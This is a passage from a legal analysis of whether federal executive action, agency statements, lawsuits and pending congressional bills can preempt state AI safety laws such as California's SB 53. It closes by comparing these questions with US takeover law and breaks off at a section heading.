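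Courts begin with a presumption against preemption, which dates from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947). In areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as health and safety, a challenger must show that Congress had a "clear and manifest purpose" to displace state law. The presumption is weaker where the federal government has long had the leading role, as the Court held in a 2000 case about rules for oil tankers. The administration could argue that frontier AI is closer to shipping because it affects national security. But SB 53 aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which is a traditional state responsibility. The Court does not apply the presumption when a statute has an express preemption clause, so courts might be less sceptical of preemption under a future federal AI law that included one.

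### Why a president's policy does not preempt

A president's policy preferences do not override state law under the Supremacy Clause. After a ruling by the International Court of Justice, President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican nationals. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that he couldn't impose that duty on the states without authority from Congress. It held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that the enforcement "priorities or preferences" of federal officials don't displace state law either.

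Presidents have more power to displace state law in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that agreements the president had made with Germany, Austria and France displaced a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. That power rests on the president's constitutional role in dealing with other countries, so applying it to a domestic order about state AI laws would be hard to justify.

An agency also needs authority from Congress before its regulations can preempt state law. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from overriding how states calculated telephone companies' costs, because Congress had left that subject to the states. An agency therefore can't gain power over AI just by declaring that uniform national rules would be useful.

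### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and calls on the administration to work with Congress on a national standard. Until that standard exists, the order directs federal agencies to act against the state laws the administration considers most burdensome.

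The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. Then-Attorney General Pam Bondi announced it on January 9, 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo listed three grounds for suing: a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is otherwise illegal.

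The task force could only ask judges to apply existing law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this approach with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act's limits on state emission standards for new cars, where Congress itself chose uniform national rules. A state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it or the legislature changes it, so a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the executive order would still risk a penalty.

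In an October memo, Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, replaced the group with a larger Super Intelligence Task Force that deals mainly with criminals and foreign states misusing AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force took over the group's staff and open matters, and it also handles civil suits that the department brings. The department can therefore still sue a state, but that is no longer its AI task force's only purpose.

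Executive Order 14365 also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous state AI laws by March 11, 2026. The list had to include any law that requires models to alter truthful outputs, or that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 could fall into the second category.

Two other measures depend on the list. Within 90 days of its publication, the chairman of the FCC must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws. On paper, this is the order's most direct threat to SB 53, but the FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and Congress has never told it to oversee how companies test AI models. The FCC also lost a similar case in 2019, *Mozilla v. FCC*, in which a federal appeals court ruled that it couldn't bar all state net-neutrality rules after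 disclaiming most of its authority over broadband providers.

### The threat to broadband money

The second measure concerns the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. The order makes states with AI laws on the Commerce list ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the money left over after a state has paid to build networks. It also tells agencies to consider making other discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it receives the money.

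Congress may attach conditions to federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of certain highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. A condition must be clear enough that a state knows what it is agreeing to, and it must relate to the purpose of the grant, as the drinking age relates to road safety. Congress also may not threaten a loss so large that a state has no real choice. The Court held in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) that Congress had done this by threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget.

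California would struggle to show coercion of that kind. Its allocation from the broadband programme was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the state's annual budget, and only part of that is at stake. California's better argument is that Congress never made AI policy a condition of the grants. The 2021 statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over how states spend the money, but it doesn't mention state AI laws. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the first Trump administration couldn't withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress hadn't authorised that condition.

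To supply the missing link, the order requires Commerce to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws could undermine the broadband programme and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. That link seems weak, since a rural family's internet access doesn't depend on whether OpenAI publishes a safety framework. The order also limits the condition to what federal law allows, which gives states considerable room to challenge it.

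Even a lawful condition wouldn't preempt anything. A state could turn down the money and keep enforcing its AI law.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The executive order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, the same March 11 deadline to explain when its statute preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC released a proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 1 after a 2–0 vote.

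Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission reasons that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers answers towards another goal is deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. A company can't excuse deliberate steering by pointing to a state law that required it. A state law that requires such deception is, in the FTC's words, "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

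The proposal lets a company obey both federal and state law, which answers the impossibility argument. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that its system puts certain goals ahead of what users ask for. Suppose the invented developer Alder AI sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a state law makes it adjust the rankings so that they don't disadvantage older people. Alder can obey both laws by making the adjustment and telling employers about it every time they open the tool.

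The FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter suggest it could argue that state laws like Colorado's make deception more likely because they pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This argument is also weak, because section 5 is meant to stop companies from misleading people, and a state law that leaves companies free to tell the truth doesn't obstruct that purpose. States have also enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside the FTC Act for decades.

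In its comment on the proposal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes the more basic objection that the commission can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced (EFF (2026)). The Electronic Privacy Information Center agrees and adds that the commission hasn't shown why obeying a state law would deceive anyone (EPIC (2026)).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cannot preempt state AI laws with a policy statement alone. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and courts have refused to let agencies preempt state law this way. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared in the introduction to a regulation that its approval of a drug label overrode state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and let a patient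 who had lost an arm keep her damages. The FTC Act, however, is a federal statute, so it would override a state law that actually forced companies to lie to customers, with or without a policy statement, although the FTC would have difficulty finding such a law.

Comments on the proposed statement closed on July 31. The commission hadn't adopted it when PYMNTS later published *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*, and no final version has been reported since. The proposal may still influence companies, since a developer that changes its model to satisfy a state now has to worry about a federal investigation. It has little bearing on SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, since none of them specifies what answers a developer's models should give.

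### The suits over Colorado's and Minnesota's laws

The executive order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which was passed in 2024 and due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or medical care, to take reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination included unintended effects that fall more heavily on a protected group. Developers also had to disclose how they assessed and reduced the risk.

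xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on April 9. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, the company argued that the act would force it to retrain or constrain Grok to express the state's views on fairness. xAI also claimed that Colorado was regulating other states, because a system that affected a single Colorado resident would be covered wherever the company built and ran it.

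The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pressing companies to discriminate in order to avoid unequal results, while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Neither complaint appears to have relied on preemption by a federal statute, though the administration had described preemption as a main purpose of its campaign. The department needed a constitutional claim because there was no federal AI statute to invoke.

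The court never ruled on the original act. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed in late April not to enforce it while lawmakers considered a replacement, according to Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026), and the legislature rewrote it in May. The administration can fairly count this as a success, but the outcome set no precedent that other states have to follow. The rewrite also did not satisfy the FTC, which complained in July that developers might still be liable when their customers use AI in a discriminatory way.

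The department has also backed xAI against Minnesota, which bars companies from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people with their services. Each violation can cost a company $500,000. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts too much protected speech. The trial judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

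In August the Justice Department told the court that Minnesota's ban covers conduct that federal law allows, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn People Nude*. That isn't enough for preemption, because states may generally forbid things that Congress has left alone. But xAI appealed, and on October 2 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Unlike the frontier laws, the ban forbids companies to offer a capability at all. The court suspended it within about two months, without relying on a federal AI statute.

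Nobody appears to have sued yet to block SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois act.

### One state regulating the nation

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits how states may regulate that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a law that treats everyone alike fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

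Opponents of state AI laws often argue more broadly that a state violates the Constitution if its law changes how companies behave everywhere. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so the cost of new barns fell mostly on farmers in states like Iowa. The justices nevertheless agreed that the Constitution has no general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. Companies that sell goods in several states normally have to follow the rules of each.

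The justices were less united on the *Pike* claim that California's burden on commerce was excessive. Five voted to dismiss it, for different reasons, and the other four would have let the producers pursue it. A developer could therefore still bring a *Pike* claim, but it would need evidence of real costs to interstate trade beyond the work of reading several statutes.

The Court also distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, as an Illinois statute on corporate takeovers once did. xAI tried to fit Colorado's law into that category. Its objection would be strongest against a law that covered a model with no users in the state because the model happened to affect one resident. Most AI laws apply to companies that choose to do business in the state, so they much more closely resemble California's pork rule.

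### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, but the Supreme Court gives states more freedom over commercial information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that clients might still owe court costs. A state may generally require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts demand a much better justification if the required statement is an opinion or concerns a controversial subject.

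xAI is testing these rules against a California law, AB 2013, that has required developers of generative AI since January 1, 2026 to post a summary of their training data. The summary covers things like the sources of the datasets, their approximate size and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. It does not have to reproduce the data or reveal a model's weights. xAI argues that the duty compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

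On March 5, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law, ruling only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that a company's choice of datasets could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had offered generalisations about the industry and hadn't shown what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which did not help xAI's case.

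xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label, which seems about right as far as the First Amendment is concerned. A company either licensed a dataset or it didn't, and stating which doesn't commit it to anyone's view of AI. The trade-secret claim is different, because even a short factual answer can tell a rival something valuable, and xAI could return with better evidence.

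### Testing a duty to publish a safety framework

Suppose Alder AI has its offices in Texas, sells its models in California and has enough revenue to count as a large developer. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework. Alder asks a federal judge to block only that requirement.

An express preemption claim would fail because no federal statute has a clause about state AI safety laws. A field preemption claim would be only slightly stronger. Federal law touches AI through export controls, securities filings and military purchasing, but it has nothing like the licensing system for nuclear plants, and Congress hasn't required developers to test their models.

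The government's June 2026 testing scheme uses classified tests, but this would not make it impossible for Alder to comply with both federal law and SB 53. If Alder learned a classified result, federal law would forbid it to publish that information, and SB 53 lets a developer redact its framework to protect national security, trade secrets and public safety.

Alder might then argue that state disclosure duties are an obstacle to the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation. That preference comes from an executive order, and a federal decision not to regulate doesn't by itself bar the states from regulating. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards on boat propellers and decided against it. The Supreme Court still let the family of a woman killed by a propeller sue the manufacturer under state law.

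The Commerce Clause wouldn't help Alder much either. Writing a framework costs far less than rebuilding pig barns, and the same document can serve every state. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Alder's best argument would be that California can't penalise it for leaving out models it trains and uses only in Texas, because that conduct has no connection to California. The state would answer that an escaped model or a cyberattack could easily reach Californians.

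Alder's strongest claim is under the First Amendment, because a framework contains judgments as well as facts. Alder has to explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it weighs the evidence. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define terms such as hate speech and extremism. The same year it blocked a duty on online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though those assessments went to state officials rather than the public. In both cases, the court objected to making companies give opinions on controversial subjects.

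California would reply that those laws were really about what people may say online, while SB 53 is about accidents, weapons and cyberattacks. SB 53 also lets Alder choose its own standards and describe them in its own words.

California's argument seems stronger, though Alder could reply that a model's instructions for making a weapon are also words.

The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 will be an early sign of whether states can make AI developers explain how they judge catastrophic risk. If the court won't let California require a list of datasets, a duty to explain those judgments would be very vulnerable to challenge. A win for California would be weaker evidence, because requiring companies to disclose facts about training data is easier to defend than requiring them to disclose opinions about danger.

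If Alder won, a developer that no longer had to publish a framework could also stop making promises that the attorney general can enforce.

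## Preemption clauses in the bills before Congress

The president and federal agencies lack the authority to displace state AI laws by themselves, but Congress could do it with a preemption clause. Both main House texts of 2026 would probably stop California from requiring developers to publish a safety framework. They differ on whether a state could still forbid a dangerous release. A revision announced in November would let stricter state laws stand.

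### The moratorium and the White House framework

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would have put almost nothing in place of those laws. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

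The White House tried again on March 20, 2026, asking Congress in an outline called the National AI Legislative Framework to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. States would keep their zoning laws, their rules for their own use of AI, and their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. The outline doesn't specify which burdens are undue, so a judge couldn't tell from it whether California's SB 53 should be preempted.

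### A three-year bar on rules about development

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much more precise text, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. They later based their FRONTIER Act on this 269-page discussion draft. For three years, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", including laws already in force. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over deployed models, such as how companies offer and use them.

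The draft's definition of development extended well beyond training to include "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets the safety thresholds for release. The draft would therefore preempt state requirements to publish a safety framework, since a framework mostly describes how a developer makes those decisions, and state requirements to have the decisions audited. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office accepted both results for the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office also expected the draft to preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and parts of a California law on watermarking AI content.

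A ban on releasing a model that fails a test is a closer case, because the state could argue that it was regulating the release, which happens at deployment. But Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (Lawfare, 2026) predicts that courts would look at a law's effect, whatever the legislature called it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk as a command to slaughterhouses, whose operations only federal law could regulate. A release ban that depends on a safety test would similarly dictate what a developer must do before deployment, so it would probably be preempted.

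A damages suit for negligence or product liability would survive preemption because those laws apply to carmakers as well as AI developers. A state statute that made only AI developers liable for careless training would be much more likely to be preempted.

### Why the line between development and deployment matters

Many state laws fall on both sides of the draft's line between development and deployment. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer teenagers a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law regulates deployment if a company can comply by adding a filter to a finished model, but a court might decide that it regulates development if the only realistic way to comply is to retrain the model. Bullock thinks Idaho's law on conversational AI could have this problem. He also expects the draft to displace a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material,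 even though the draft had no child-safety rules to replace it.

The line matters most for a state that wants to stop a release. After deployment, a state can still act against a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it can't act effectively against one whose weights are public. The draft would have let states regulate an open model only after release, when it was too late to prevent its spread.

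Accidents during testing also happen before deployment, so a state could not have regulated how developers isolate their agents in tests. Claims under general law, such as California's nuisance suit over the Hugging Face break-in, would still have been allowed.

### The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, drops the distinction between development and deployment as its main test. Section 9(b) instead bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that work, and incident reporting. AB 2013 would probably survive, since a summary of training data has little to do with catastrophic risk.

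The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations created after the bill passes, SB 53 would survive, because it has been in force since January 2026. If it means obligations added to the federal ones, SB 53's disclosure duties would be preempted. Rep. Trahan's office said in a July summary that the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act. A court would probably adopt the second reading, but the summary is not part of the statute. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the state laws in the bill.

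On this reading, the clause would preempt a state duty to publish a safety framework because it covers disclosure of a developer's "policies, procedures, frameworks, or practices" on catastrophic risk. It would also preempt a state audit requirement because it covers any audit or evaluation by someone other than the developer.

Section 9's effect on a release ban depends on who runs the test. If a state requires an outside laboratory to certify a model before release, section 9 covers that as an "approval as a condition of" release. But a state could let the developer run the test and forbid the release of a model that fails, similar to the ban in New York's original RAISE Act. Such a law requires no disclosure, outside auditor or incident report, so section 9(b) doesn't seem to cover it.

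A state ban would probably stand, though a developer would argue that the bill preserves state rules on deployment only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "release". That argument is weak because the phrase limits an exception to section 9(b), and a law outside section 9(b) needs no exception. The developer could also argue that a ban would obstruct the federal emergency power to suspend a model, but the bill makes that power exclusive only among federal officials. Oddly, the bill would displace the milder state measures and leave the strictest one in place, presumably because its drafters had the existing state laws in mind.

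Damages suits would survive under an exception for "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. The exception matters because courts sometimes treat damages as a form of regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter because they would impose state "requirements" on a device that federal regulators had approved. Without the exception, a developer could make the same argument against a claim that it failed to warn the public about a dangerous model.

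Court orders under general law are less secure from preemption. Florida has asked a judge to make OpenAI get a third party's approval before developing new models. Florida would rely on its general consumer law, but the order would target one AI developer and require the kind of outside approval that section 9 covers. OpenAI would have a good argument that the state couldn't enforce the order.

### Gaps between the federal and state duties

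Section 9(b) has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's bar would have lasted three years. The section would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year after that to publish their federal frameworks. In the meantime, no state could enforce its own framework duty, and the companies could take down the frameworks they had already published.

Some companies would stay outside the federal framework duty permanently. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder AI, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. SB 53 treats Alder as a large developer and requires it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act's framework duty starts at $1 billion of spending, so Alder would be exempt. Section 9(b) would still protect Alder from California's requirement, because the section defines a developer as almost anyone who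 builds or owns an AI model. Alder would have to publish a federal report on each new frontier model, but it would no longer need a framework.

In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive federal safety reports and could sue developers for violating the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, potentially far more than SB 53 allows. A state that kept its own release ban could also use the federal reports to learn about a dangerous model, though the reports might not arrive until the model is released.

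### The November floor

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces section 9(b)'s bar with "floor preemption". The revised bill would preempt state laws weaker than the federal bill but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan has not published the full text, so the last column of the table relies on that description.

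| State measure | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November 19 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Falls for three years: "specifically regulating the development" | Probably falls: "policies, procedures, frameworks, or practices" | Stands if "more protective" |
| Required outside audit | Falls for three years: "specifically regulating the development" | Probably falls: "assessment, audit, evaluation" | Stands if "more protective" |
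| Ban on releasing a model that fails a test | Probably falls for three years: "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" | Falls if an outsider's "approval" is required; otherwise probably stands | Probably stands as "more protective", since the bill as introduced has no such ban |
| Damages suit after harm | Stands: "generally applicable" | Stands: "generally applicable laws" | Probably stands, if the revision keeps the same exception |

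If a federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective. If the bill doesn't say who, judges will decide in cases where a developer challenges a state law or raises preemption as a defence. Congress has handled this in different ways before. Federal health-privacy rules define when a state law is "more stringent" and largely leave disputes to the courts. A 1999 law on financial privacy leaves a similar decision to a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

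A judge seems a better choice than the Commerce Department to decide whether a state AI law is more protective than the federal rules. If the department decided, an administration hostile to state AI laws could find most of them weaker. But a judge would need more guidance than the words "more protective".

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. But SB 53's framework duty covers companies like Alder that the federal duty leaves out, so SB 53 as a whole is neither stronger nor weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would solve that problem. The federal deadline would replace California's, and California's framework duty would still bind Alder. Some duties would be hard to compare even individually. A state might require developers to publish every dangerous test result in full, which would inform the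 public but could also help criminals.

### One standard or fifty

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says companies need a consistent national approach. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

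Schruers gave a more persuasive example at a December 1 debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some laws require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. Small companies may leave a state if complying becomes too difficult.

Those costs are real, but they come mainly from laws that section 9(b) would leave in place. The three frontier laws share most of their text and apply to only a few companies, so preempting them would save the industry little now. The case for one standard would be stronger if ten states each required a different audit of the same model.

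Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has done much less than the states. Roll Call (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" and said the June draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year bar in a June 16 letter, predicting that the industry would use it in court against many kinds of state laws.

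Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, signed the letter. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate. By that measure section 9(b) is worse, because it would last until Congress repealed it. But he also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and those are the main subject of section 9(b).

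Bullock takes a position between these two. He calls the June draft's oversight the best federal framework yet proposed, because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules that states lack the capacity to write and enforce. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. Commerce could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. California also has no realistic way to make xAI improve the bare framework it published under SB 53.

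Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. It would have displaced too many laws unrelated to catastrophic risk and stopped states from responding in 2027 and 2028 as models became more dangerous. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that the rules of 2026 might have stayed in place indefinitely. He would accept a narrower trade in which Congress displaces state rules only on the subjects it regulates itself.

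This seems the most convincing of the three positions, and section 9(b) comes close to the trade he describes. To complete it, Congress would have to close the gaps for companies like Alder and for the year before the federal framework duty begins. Nat Purser of the research institute AVERI, who had concerns about the June draft, welcomed the FRONTIER Act's "narrower preemption" in a statement republished by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption clause and the lack of a whistleblower channel, in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive preemption, since it doesn't regulate developer disclosures, audits or incident reports.

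### Where the bills stand after the elections

No preemption clause has become law. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the June draft as a single bill. Eleven bills containing most of the rest of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but neither has been reported.

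The November elections weakened the case for a broad clause. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, and Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI had already said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Some conservatives also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

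Trahan's floor would suit the new majority better, but Republicans and the industry were willing to consider federal safety duties partly because those duties would replace state ones. Under a floor, a developer would have to meet the federal duties and any stricter state duties. President Trump, who wants a single "minimally burdensome" standard, would also have to sign the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

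States may act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. If some of those states pass frontier laws in 2027 that differ from California's, companies will have a stronger argument for a single standard, and Congress will have more state laws to preempt.

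## Does the law of corporate control apply to AI?

Corporate-control doctrine governs who can buy OpenAI or Anthropic, but not whether either company may release a model. American courts developed this body of law, which divides power over hostile takeovers among boards, states and the federal government, decades before frontier AI models existed. Most of the comparison between takeovers and model releases fails, though it is appealing because Illinois once let a state official block takeover bids nationwide, until the Supreme Court ended that power.

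### How three layers share a takeover

In a hostile takeover, a bidder seeks control of a company against its directors' wishes. The bidder usually makes a tender offer, a public invitation to all stockholders to sell their shares at a stated price, normally above the market price. If enough of them accept, the bidder can elect its own board.

The Williams Act of 1968 regulates disclosure and timing in tender offers, which are public offers to buy shares directly from stockholders. A bidder who seeks more than 5% of a class of shares in such an offer has to disclose its identity, the source of its money and any plans for major changes to the company. Under the act and the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the offer stays open for at least 20 business days, stockholders can withdraw their shares while it is open, and everyone who sells gets the same price. The act doesn't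 let the SEC reject a bid because the price is too low or because the bidder would run the company badly.

State law decides what the directors may do in response. Directors who defeat a bid also save their own jobs, so Delaware's courts examine their motives more closely than the business judgment rule normally allows. The leading case is *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). Mesa, run by the investor T. Boone Pickens, offered $54 in cash for just enough Unocal shares to reach a majority and planned to pay the remaining stockholders in risky debt. Even stockholders who thought the price too low had a reason to sell quickly. Unocal responded by offering $72 a share to everyone except Mesa. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the directors had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company and responded proportionately.

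A board loses much of that freedom once it decides to sell. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon favored one buyer by giving it an option on valuable assets, which in effect ended the bidding. The court held that once a sale of the company is inevitable, the directors must try to get stockholders the best price.

Two other decisions keep federal disclosure law out of these questions. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), a company that owned 95% of a lumber business used a Delaware merger procedure to buy out the remaining stockholders at $150 a share, though they said the shares were worth at least $772. The Supreme Court held that an unfair price doesn't violate the main federal anti-fraud rule if nobody deceived the sellers. The stockholders could ask a Delaware court to appraise their shares.

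The SEC later tried to stop listed companies from reducing existing stockholders' voting power, for example by issuing shares with extra votes. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), because Congress had let the agency regulate how companies ask for votes, not how many votes a share carries. For the same reason, the SEC probably couldn't have used those powers to object to the Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the votes, provided investors knew about it.

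### The official who could block a bid

In January 1979 MITE Corporation, a Delaware company with its offices in Connecticut, offered to buy Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois company, for $28 a share, about $4 above the market price. MITE made the federal disclosures but did not comply with the Illinois Business Take-Over Act, and asked a federal court to strike it down.

Illinois required a bidder to notify the secretary of state and the target company 20 business days before an offer took effect. During that time the target's managers could lobby its stockholders, but the bidder couldn't tell them about the offer. The secretary could also call a hearing, with no deadline for finishing it, and had to block any offer that was "inequitable". The act covered some companies incorporated in other states, and the secretary could in theory have blocked a bid for a company with no stockholders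 in Illinois. At Chicago Rivet, 27% of stockholders lived in Illinois.

The Supreme Court struck the act down in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), but the justices disagreed about why. Only three concluded that the Williams Act preempted it. They thought Congress had deliberately favoured neither bidders nor managers and had left the choice to informed stockholders. Congress had considered an advance-notice requirement like the one in Illinois and dropped it.

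Four justices objected that Illinois was directly regulating sales between people in other states. A majority of five agreed only on a narrower ground, the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The burden was large because one official could deprive stockholders everywhere of the chance to sell at a premium. The benefits were doubtful because federal law already gave stockholders most of the same protections. Illinois had also exempted companies that bought their own shares, so Chicago Rivet could make a competing offer at $30 without following the rules that were supposed to protect its investors.

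Illinois argued that it was regulating only the internal affairs of its own corporations. The Court answered that a stockholder's sale of shares to an outsider is not one of the company's internal affairs, and that Illinois had no legitimate interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies incorporated elsewhere.

### What Indiana did differently

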